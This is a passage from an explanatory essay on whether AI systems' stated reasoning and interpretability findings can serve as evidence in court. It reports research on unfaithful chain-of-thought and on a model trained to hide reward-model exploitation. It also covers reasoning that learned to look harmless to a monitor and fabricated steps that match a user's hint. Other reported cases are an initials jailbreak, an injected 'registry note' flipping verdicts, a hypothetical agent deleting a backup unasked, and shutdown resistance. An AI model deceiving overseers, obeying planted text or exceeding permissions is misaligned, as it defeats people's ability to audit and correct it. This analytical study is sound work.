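- SCOTUS contains US Supreme Court opinions. The model decides whether an opinion is about, say, criminal procedure, and then whether it is about economic activity.
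- ContractNLI contains non-disclosure agreements. The model decides whether an agreement includes one obligation, and then whether it includes another.
- CaseHOLD contains excerpts from US court decisions that cite an earlier case. The model picks the earlier case's holding, or legal ruling, from five candidates. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the earlier case with "Doe v. Roe".

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. Their verdicts changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of the ECHR and SCOTUS cases, 43.3% to 50.0% of the ContractNLI cases, and 0% to 21.7% of the CaseHOLD cases. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it.

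The high naming rates don't show much, because the instructions required the models to name an authority. A model asked about Article 8 would typically repeat "Article 8" in its first sentence.

The low rates of change are also weaker evidence than they look. If the facts violate neither article, a model that applies both correctly will answer "no violation" twice. In CaseHOLD, only a name changed. The rest of the excerpt may have been enough to identify the holding, in which case a good law student would also have picked the same one whatever the earlier case was called. (The 0% comes from just 18 usable cases.)

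A fairer test uses only cases where the right answers differ, so a model that was always right would always change its verdict. In these cases, the models changed their verdicts 21.4% to 53.3% of the time on ECHR, 33.3% to 66.7% on SCOTUS and 50.0% to 66.7% on ContractNLI, where each model had only 10 to 12 usable cases.

Even here, a model might consult the law and get it wrong. Suppose it answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes on the two questions are unrelated. Its verdict will change if it gets both right or both wrong, which has a probability of

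$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A model that is right 80% of the time would change its verdict in only 68% of cases, even if it carefully considered each law. The table applies the same calculation to each model's accuracy in the main experiment and compares the result with how often the model actually changed its verdict.

| Model | ECHR: expected from its accuracy | ECHR: actual | SCOTUS: expected from its accuracy | SCOTUS: actual |
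|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 48% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 52% | 61% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 53% | 87% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 21% | 61% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56% | 43% | 72% | 67% |

In all ten comparisons, the models changed their verdicts less often than expected from their accuracy. The calculation is rough because the accuracy figures come from a different sample and cover only one of the two questions. With 30 cases, some of the smaller gaps could also be due to chance. But the pattern fits a weaker version of Sadhu and colleagues' conclusion, that the facts often pushed these models towards the same verdict whichever law they had to apply.

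A changed verdict doesn't prove that the law mattered either. In the main ECHR comparison, rewording the question alone changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts. Replacing the second article with a made-up authority changed between 10.0% and 51.7% of them. For two of the five models, the made-up authority changed more verdicts than the real article did.

Sadhu and colleagues also added a fake "registry note" to the case facts, telling the model to find a violation. The models found one in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, and the paper contrasts this with how rarely their verdicts followed the law. The comparison is unfair because the models would often have found a violation without the note. The note changed their verdicts in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. Only one of the five models changed its verdict more often in response to the note than to the change of article. Even so, a party that can insert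 a sentence into the file could sometimes reverse the verdict, and the reasoning might still cite the right article.

The largest model in the study, with 70 billion weights, changed its verdict in 76.7% of the SCOTUS cases, more than any other model, but in only 40.0% of the ECHR cases. The results don't show how today's leading models would do, so a court that wanted to rely on one would need someone to repeat the test on it.

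### When a task needs the steps

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning isn't an explanation until somebody has checked it. To count as faithful, they say, the steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them, and they must include every cause that mattered. (They don't require a model to write down every calculation.)

In the hint experiments, models left out causes of their answers. In other cases, a model writes down steps that don't lead to its answer. For example, it may work out the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and later use 13 without mentioning the correction. In one test, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues think the design of these networks is partly responsible. A network does many calculations at once and can often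 reach the same answer by several routes, but its text has to describe one step after another.

Some researchers reply that a model sometimes needs to write out its steps. A person multiplying two long numbers has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a model may have to do the same, which would make its text part of the calculation. Written reasoning that left a lot out would still help catch misconduct that takes planning. Barez and colleagues accept much of this and suggest judging written reasoning task by task.

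The experiments described earlier support both sides. One model decided partway through its reasoning to convert a hexadecimal number to decimal, and this led it to the right answer. But when researchers rewrote the reasoning of the driving model AutoVLA, the car's path hardly changed.

In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) looked inside one small model, Qwen 3-4B, to distinguish reasoning that affects the answer from reasoning that doesn't. The model had to recognise hateful or harmful requests for music playlists, and the researchers inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning. In "easy" cases, the step affected the model's internal state only briefly. In "hard" cases, the effect lasted for several more steps. But the researchers had classed a case as hard if inserted errors made the model's answers worse, so lasting effects are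 unsurprising there. The experiment shows that some reasoning matters to the answer, but it doesn't show that such reasoning can be identified by how difficult the task looks.

Even when writing out steps helps a model, it may help for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models failed problems, then solved them when researchers gave them meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, to process before answering. Other models did about as well when trained on corrupted reasoning steps as when trained on correct ones. The extra text may help by letting a model do more computation before it answers.

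A lawyer might ask whether a model could have made the decision without writing out its reasoning. A model that rejects a job application after reading one page probably could have, so the reasons it wrote may have played no part in the decision. An agent that spends hours breaking into a server has to keep track of what it has tried, so its notes are more likely to show how it broke in, though they may still not show why it chose to. This kind of evidence is getting weaker because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

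Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A court given a harmless-looking transcript would therefore want to know whether the developer had rewarded the model during training for how its reasoning looked.

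### Reporting preferences

More encouraging evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers knew roughly what the right account was. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a set of random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light, and each character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. If $\omega_i$ is the weight on attribute *i*, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' values for it, the character chose whichever option had the larger total:

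$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i a_i \quad \text{or} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i b_i$$

Plunkett and colleagues trained the model on 50 choices by each character, without showing it the weights. They then had it make 50 new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights it was applying. Finally, in separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute.

The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the estimated ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without the training, GPT-4o could only guess, and its correlation was 0.10. The trained model couldn't have inferred the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. It also couldn't have inferred them from its earlier choices, because it couldn't see those when it answered.

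Training on correct reports then made the model's own reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained it on the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half, and the correlation rose to 0.74. The training also helped with preferences that nobody had deliberately given the model. On 100 new characters, whose preferences it had to make up, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

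This is good evidence that a model can have usable information about its own general tendencies, but not that it can explain a particular decision. The estimated weights summarise 50 choices, and Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character. They never asked the model to make one choice and then explain it.

A model's report of its weights can be nearly right and still be wrong about a single choice. Suppose the model gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and natural light a weight of 50, but reports 50 and 60. Flat A scores 0.5 higher than flat B for ceiling height on the model's scale, flat B scores 0.5 higher for light, and the flats are otherwise alike. The model would choose flat A, although the weights it reported favor flat B.

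| | Ceiling height (favours A) | Natural light (favours B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weights | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | A |
| Reported weights | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | B |

The model picks flat A because of the flat's ceilings, but anyone who trusted the model's report would expect it to pick flat B. Close cases like this are probably common in court, since people seldom sue over a decision that had only one possible outcome.

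Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the model introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may simply have taught it to describe Macbeth's preferences. That wouldn't matter to a court if the description were accurate, but it makes it harder to know whether the model can accurately describe decisions that involve more than weighing a few attributes. A bank's model might describe quite well how it weighs income and debts but still miss the effect of a postcode.

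To check whether the model's report was accurate, Plunkett and colleagues first had to estimate the weights from its choices. An expert who does the same with a bank's model already has the weights and hardly needs the report. Self-reports would be more useful for suggesting what to test. They would also be more useful if their accuracy on questions experts can check predicted their accuracy on questions experts can't.

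### People misreport their reasons too

A common reply is that people are no better at explaining their reasoning, yet courts listen to them every day. The best-known evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 psychology paper *Telling more than we can know*. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices much as an onlooker would, by thinking of what would plausibly cause someone to make them.

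A language model's account of its reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which the right answer to every example question was in the same position, such as option B. The models then often chose that position, but never mentioned it in their reasoning.

People will even explain choices they didn't make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps, and some justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

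The stakes of these choices were low, and people may know their reasons better when they have deliberated. Plunkett and colleagues cite studies that asked people how they weigh attributes, with mixed results. The highest correlation in these studies was about 0.80, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.74 after training.

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. When a judge explains a ruling, people accept an account of what she believed and was trying to achieve, without asking what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues thought the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for a machine. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and applied their argument to areas including automated transport.

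Barez and colleagues also defend a higher standard. They point out that when a matter is important, one can check people's accounts against other evidence, such as official documents, while users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Training can also teach a model, deliberately or not, to keep its objectives out of its text, and people don't normally go through anything similar. Finally, examining a model's internal state doesn't raise the legal and moral objections that rule out examining a person's brain for her real reasons.

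Zerilli and colleagues give good reason not to reject an explanation merely because it leaves out the model's internal calculations. But an account in terms of beliefs and aims can still be false, and courts don't simply accept such accounts from people. In *Foster*, the Supreme Court compared the prosecutors' stated reasons with their notes. A court would apply no double standard if it likewise looked for evidence that a model's stated reasons were the real ones.

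The check can also be easier to do on a model than on people. Nobody could rerun the Somerset councillors' vote to see whether they would still have banned stag hunting if they hadn't thought it cruel. An expert can delete the caseworker's note from the benefits file and run the model again, if she has the model, the rest of the file and some reason to suspect the note.

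## What can be read inside a network about alternatives and reasons?

Deleting the caseworker's note only helps if somebody already suspects the note. Reruns also don't settle whether the agent that deleted the backup without asking permission had considered asking. An expert who has the model's weights can look for an answer in its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. Each layer of Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with public weights, produces 5,376 unlabeled numbers for every token the model reads.

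### Three claims that need separate evidence

It is easy to claim too much after looking inside a network. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims, which for the backup agent would be:

- Its activations contained information about asking for permission.
- It computed with that information, for example by working out what would happen if it asked.
- The information affected its choice to delete the backup.

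If only the first claim is true, asking was a represented option but not a considered one.

An expert tests for the presence of information with a probe. She collects activations from many runs, notes which runs had the property she is looking for, and fits a simple formula that tells them apart. If *h* is a list of activations, a typical probe calculates

$$\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

where *W* and *b* are the numbers she fits, and softmax is the formula that turned the car's scores for "bag" and "person" into probabilities.

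A successful probe shows that a model contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict what the model will write several steps later, but counting in twos doesn't require planning. Similarly, if the backup agent's instructions include a sentence about asking for permission, a probe may well find traces of it in the agent's activations, whether or not the sentence affected what the agent did.

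To find out whether information affects a choice, the expert has to change that information. In *activation patching*, she runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and sees whether the output changes. For example, she could copy activations from a run in which the agent asked for permission into one in which it was about to delete the backup. If the agent then asks for permission, the copied activations can change its decision. Showing what the model computed is harder because she has to follow the information from one part of the network to the next.

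### Chess and Sokoban

Board games are the easiest case to study because a researcher can list the legal moves and work out which is best. AlphaGo's search program kept a count of the moves it explored. But a neural network can pick a move without a search program, and researchers have looked for signs that such networks look ahead internally.

In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. In positions where the engine found a single best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. They also altered the network's activations and found that those on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of move. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues ran similar tests on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their probes could read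 the network's planned route, and changing the plan in its activations changed how it played.

Findings from games also have to be stated carefully. A network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello represents the current position, and researchers have changed its moves by changing that representation. Sion points out that representing the current position isn't the same as representing what would happen after a move the network doesn't make. Chess researchers also know the options in advance, but nobody has a complete list of what an agent could do on a company's server.

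### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence that a language model represents alternatives comes from a poem. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called *attribution graphs*, which their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out in more detail. It works like this:

1. A single neuron in the model usually does several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in, called a transcoder, to do the work of the model's neurons with 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas.
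2. They labelled features by reading the texts that activated them most.
3. For each prompt, they combined the stand-in with the model's own attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They added correction terms for whatever the stand-in got wrong.
4. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, dropped the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand. The result is the attribution graph.
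5. The graph describes the stand-in, so they tested it on Claude itself by suppressing or adding features and watching what Claude wrote.

For example, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a weaker one directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

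Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that Claude didn't plan its rhymes. Instead, they found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made Claude write a line ending in "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, so Claude was writing towards its rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time.

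The experiment is good evidence that "rabbit" was represented and affected the line, and that "habit" was an alternative Claude could fall back on. It is weaker evidence that Claude compared the two, because it doesn't show why Claude used "rabbit" rather than "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even among poems, they found features for planned words in only about half. In the other poems, Claude may not have planned, or the stand-in model may have lacked the right features.

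### Do other models plan?

Some models don't plan ahead, even on the same poem. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no sign of a plan. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

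One test for planning requires a feature that points to a later word. Suppressing that feature must change the next word and the words in between, and remove the later word. Gemma-2-2B sometimes passed this test on programming problems. When it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it wrote a comma because it was going to specify "1" as the position to sort by (programmers count from zero). When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", it closed the bracket instead. On other problems it improvised, and sometimes it switched between planning and improvising from one word to the next.

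Nainani and colleagues also label a case "can't say" when the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model might only be attending to it there. Many legal disputes would probably fall into this category. For example, the backup agent's instructions may well contain the words "ask for permission", and a loan file contains the applicant's debts.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show most clearly why a probe isn't enough. They trained probes to read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. The table gives the results for the largest model in each of three families.

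| Model | Could a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Second lines that switched to the other rhyme after patching there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none |

(The 63% comes from five pairs of poems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%.)

All three models represented the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma used it there. The other two kept relying on the last word of the first line, and patching that word changed their rhymes. An intervention that changes nothing may therefore have been made in the wrong place. An expert who patched only the line break in Llama would have found no effect and might have concluded that the model wasn't preparing a rhyme.

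Ma and Rui also found that, in Gemma, information about the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of the effect of patching there.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a smaller kind of planning on the Qwen-3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "a" or "an" before it reaches "accountant". The 14-billion-weight model usually got this right. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the upcoming word was part of the reason for choosing "an". Models with 4 and 8 billion weights sometimes had the same features but still wrote "a". Multiplying the strength of those features by five often corrected the mistake. As with the obstacle in Alpamayo-1.5's lane, the model represented "accountant", but the representation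 had too little effect on the output.

Hanna and Ameisen found little long-range planning in couplets, even in larger Qwen-3 models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights, on rhymes and question answering. The results may differ partly because the two papers define a plan differently. A model that keeps attending to "grab it" at the end of a couplet's first line is using the rhyme it has to match, but it may not have selected a word yet. An expert who tells a court that a system "planned" something should have to say which definition she used.

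### Paths the model didn't take

In the rhyme experiments, researchers mostly looked for the word the model went on to write, but a court often wants to know about the option the system rejected.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small language models to find a path through a network of numbered points. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a model found one correct path, did its activations beforehand also contain information about the other? To find out, the researchers compressed the activations and the paths into short codes and measured the *mutual information* between them, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

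$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

On short problems, the activations carried 7.60 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy, but on long problems the ratio was only 1.45. The models solved 92% of the short problems and 60% of the long ones. A version trained to predict several tokens at once solved 85% of the long problems, with a ratio of 1.82.

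A ratio of 7.6 in mutual information can correspond to a much smaller difference in accuracy. Suppose each path had two equally likely codes, and someone could use the activations to guess the unused path's code correctly 90% of the time. A ratio of 7.6 would then mean guessing the decoy's code correctly about 65% of the time, and a ratio of 1.45 would mean about 84%. The result is also an average over many problems. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say their method can't interpret an individual prompt, which a court would need, and they didn't test whether the information affected the model's choice.

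Sion looked for information about a rejected option in a more controlled test. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small maze and answered "A" or "B", and Sion then used a probe to try to identify a point on the route Gemma hadn't chosen. The first probe was right about both mazes in a matched pair only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a simple program that used some facts about the text and the model's answer. This failure is weak evidence about Gemma, because the probe couldn't read even labels printed in the prompt.

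A better probe got up to 69% of pairs right. But Sion got 82% with a shortcut: identify the point on the chosen route, then pick the only other candidate. The probe might have been relying on the chosen route in the same way.

Sion then built pairs of mazes that differed in which of two continuations of the unchosen route led to a reward. Gemma's answer, the candidate labels and the activations for those labels were identical in both mazes of a pair, so anyone relying only on these would give the same answer for both and couldn't beat 50%. The new probe passed its checks, identifying a point on the chosen route among twelve candidates 88.6% of the time and the chosen continuation 75.6% of the time. It identified the unchosen continuation 52.1% of the time, and luck alone would produce a result at least this good about 18% of the time (p = 0.18).

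Gemma may still have had information about the route it rejected. Sion used one kind of probe on activations from one position, just before the answer, and the information could have been elsewhere or in a form the probe couldn't read. The probe could also have missed a weak signal. If its true advantage over guessing were about two percentage points, even a new test on 600 groups of mazes would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting it. When the rules that differed came earlier in the prompt, so that the activations for the labels could reflect them, accuracy rose to 70.3%.

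The two studies are compatible. The unused path in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' problems was as good as the one the model took, while the unchosen route in Sion's mazes was worse. In a lawsuit, the claimant usually thinks the option the system passed over was better, and neither study tested that case.

### Tracing a reason

Attribution graphs can sometimes reveal the reasons for a model's answer and the alternatives to it, as cross-examination can for a doctor's decision. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When asked for one other symptom to check for, Claude answered "visual disturbances", a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active. Her pregnancy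 had contributed most to them, followed by her blood pressure. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of those disorders.

A court would learn which diagnosis the model was working with, what pointed to it and which one it would otherwise have turned to. But this was a textbook case. In another case, the patient was a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. That is a sensible way to distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Claude had compared the two.

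The graphs can also contradict what the model writes. When Claude added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had carried the one, but the graph showed that some features represented a sum near 92 while others represented a last digit of 5, from adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active on a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where it helped produce the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year to 1998, so the feature does affect the sums.

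The misleading explanation was harmless there, but less so when a user gave Claude a hint. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do unaided. The user said they had got 4. Claude's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this figure by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, Claude produced a new cosine to match. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, Claude arrived at 8 whatever the user suggested.

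Someone who read only the text would see a calculation leading to a conclusion, when the conclusion had come first. But the graph doesn't explain why Claude relied on the hint. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model with something like a motive. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the scoring systems that developers use in training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. For example, these systems supposedly gave higher scores to poems followed by a verse about the poem, and to recipes containing chocolate. A feature representing these flaws was active in all 100 conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they weren't laid out as conversations. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of an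 extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". This time the hidden goal contributed only weakly. The answer came mostly from a habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up, although suppressing the goal features was enough to change it to "vegetables". A goal and a habit can therefore both contribute to the same answer. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test couldn't distinguish a robot with the goal of staying switched on from one that resisted shutdown out of habit, but here an expert with access to the activations could partly separate the goal from the habit.

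### Why didn't it?

Many disputes are about something a system failed to do, and attribution graphs are at their weakest here because they trace the features that were active. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, a user got around Claude's safety training by asking it to join the initials of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Claude began to comply before it refused. The graph suggested that it had put the word together letter by letter, without representing the whole word first. (A court that wanted to know what the system "knew" shouldn't assume that it had represented a word merely because it was about to write it.)

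The graph explained the words Claude wrote, but not why Claude didn't refuse sooner. To explain the delay, the researchers had to guess what was missing. They thought Claude hadn't connected the word "bomb" with the request to make one, so they strengthened a feature for making a bomb at that point, and Claude could then refuse at once. An expert asked why an agent didn't ask for permission would likewise have to propose an answer and test it, because the graph wouldn't show one.

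### Turning activations into sentences

Since graphs take practice to read, researchers have started training models to describe activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built models that answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of finding hidden properties in models. Their accuracy depends on which layer the activations come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested whether such oracles could name a secret word a model had learned. In Qwen3-8B, the oracle could read the word from layer 9 to layer 32, but in another model it did no better than chance before layer 28.

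Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a different approach, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answers in advance. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few sentences. A second copy receives only the sentences and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

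$$1-\frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the real activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average of all activations. A method scores 0 if it always guesses the average and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. This method scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data with translated questions but untranslated answers. In another case, the model repeated an earlier answer instead of using a tool's output. The descriptions mentioned the earlier answer, and attribution graphs confirmed that the model had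 relied on it.

The researchers also repeated the carrot experiment on Opus 4.6. They edited the description at the line break, changing rabbits to mice, and turned the old and new descriptions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activations, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, if two spies agree that "lovely weather" means that a parcel has arrived, the phrase conveys the news even when it's raining. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 60% to 80% of the sentences are true.

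*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that started from implausible statements. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as the normal version, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Normal versions also produce false statements, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training doesn't reduce the rate of verifiably false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually get the theme right but the details wrong, such as naming the wrong king from the right dynasty. They look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

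Editing a description isn't a perfect check either. In one test, the researchers changed a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized". The model's choices changed, which they took as evidence of what it had believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, the test shows how the model responds to that information, but not that it already held the belief.

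They also worry about how officials will read these descriptions. Anthropic's 2026 announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator who took that literally might treat a description as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

### What an expert could say about one decision

Suppose the backup agent runs on a current model, and the model's developer agrees to cooperate. An attribution graph explains one token, but the agent wrote thousands, so the expert first has to decide where to look. Suppose she chooses the sentence calling the backup redundant because, in reruns, the agent almost never asks for permission after that sentence.

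Descriptions of the activations there might keep mentioning a duplicate file. She would treat this as a lead and look for features that represent the backup as a duplicate. Then she could suppress them, rerun the agent 100 times, and compare the result with the effect of suppressing other features at random. She might find this:

| Change to the activations | Runs in which the agent asked for permission |
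|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 |
| Suppress the "duplicate" features | 64 of 100 |
| Suppress the same number of random features | 2 of 100 |

She could then tell the court that the agent's activations represented the backup as a duplicate just before the agent deleted it, and that without this information the agent would probably have asked first. That is a real reason for the decision, and it doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

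She couldn't say that it was the only reason. She also couldn't say that the agent had weighed asking against deleting, because the experiment doesn't trace such a comparison. Sion's mazes show that evidence that the agent never considered asking would be even harder to find.

If the expert found no improper influence, that would be only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose a judge thinks it as likely as not that an improper influence swayed the agent, and the expert's method would detect such an influence a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. If the expert detects nothing, the judge's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 43%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that a safety check that finds no problems should provide little reassurance.

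To use any of these methods, the expert needs the exact weights, the agent's full context, and software that can record and overwrite activations. Probes and patching can then be cheap. Sion reports spending about $4 on rented computing. Attribution graphs also require a transcoder for that model, and Ma and Rui describe training one as effectively a second training run. In 2025 Anthropic said people needed a few hours to understand the graphs even for prompts of tens of words, and an agent's context can be many thousands of words long.

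She can't do any of this if she can only prompt the model and read its replies. The supplier that sold the agent may have the same problem, since it may be renting the model from the developer. Unless the weights are public, the developer would have to give her access to them or run her tests on its own computers.

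## What can a court or regulator rely on when neither explanation is dependable?

The expert who examined the backup agent might want to tell a jury that the agent deleted the file because it represented the file as a duplicate. In a US federal court, a judge would first decide whether the jury could hear this testimony. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, describes the judge as a gatekeeper who admits only reliable expert testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls her must show that, more likely than not, her knowledge will help the jury, her testimony is based on enough facts, her methods are reliable, and she applied them reliably to this case.

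In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five factors for judging a method: whether anyone can test it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Some states still rely on general acceptance alone, and regulators often don't have to apply either test. But anyone who relies on an explanation has reason to ask the same questions about it.

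No court appears to have ruled on an explanation drawn from a model's internals. A case in which xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from stolen trade secrets might have come close, but the judge dismissed the claims because xAI hadn't connected OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft by former xAI employees. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the court therefore never considered how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used the secrets.

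### A rule for machine evidence

Rule 702 applies to experts who testify. A party could try to avoid it by giving the jury an AI system's output directly, or by calling a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. To prevent this, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the standard for experts. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice objected that the first draft could cover evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage.

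The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new draft, under which a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the output. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and showing, for example with validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes. The judge would also consider which records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. At least for admitting evidence, the drafters would accept a low error rate in place of an explanation of the system's reasoning.

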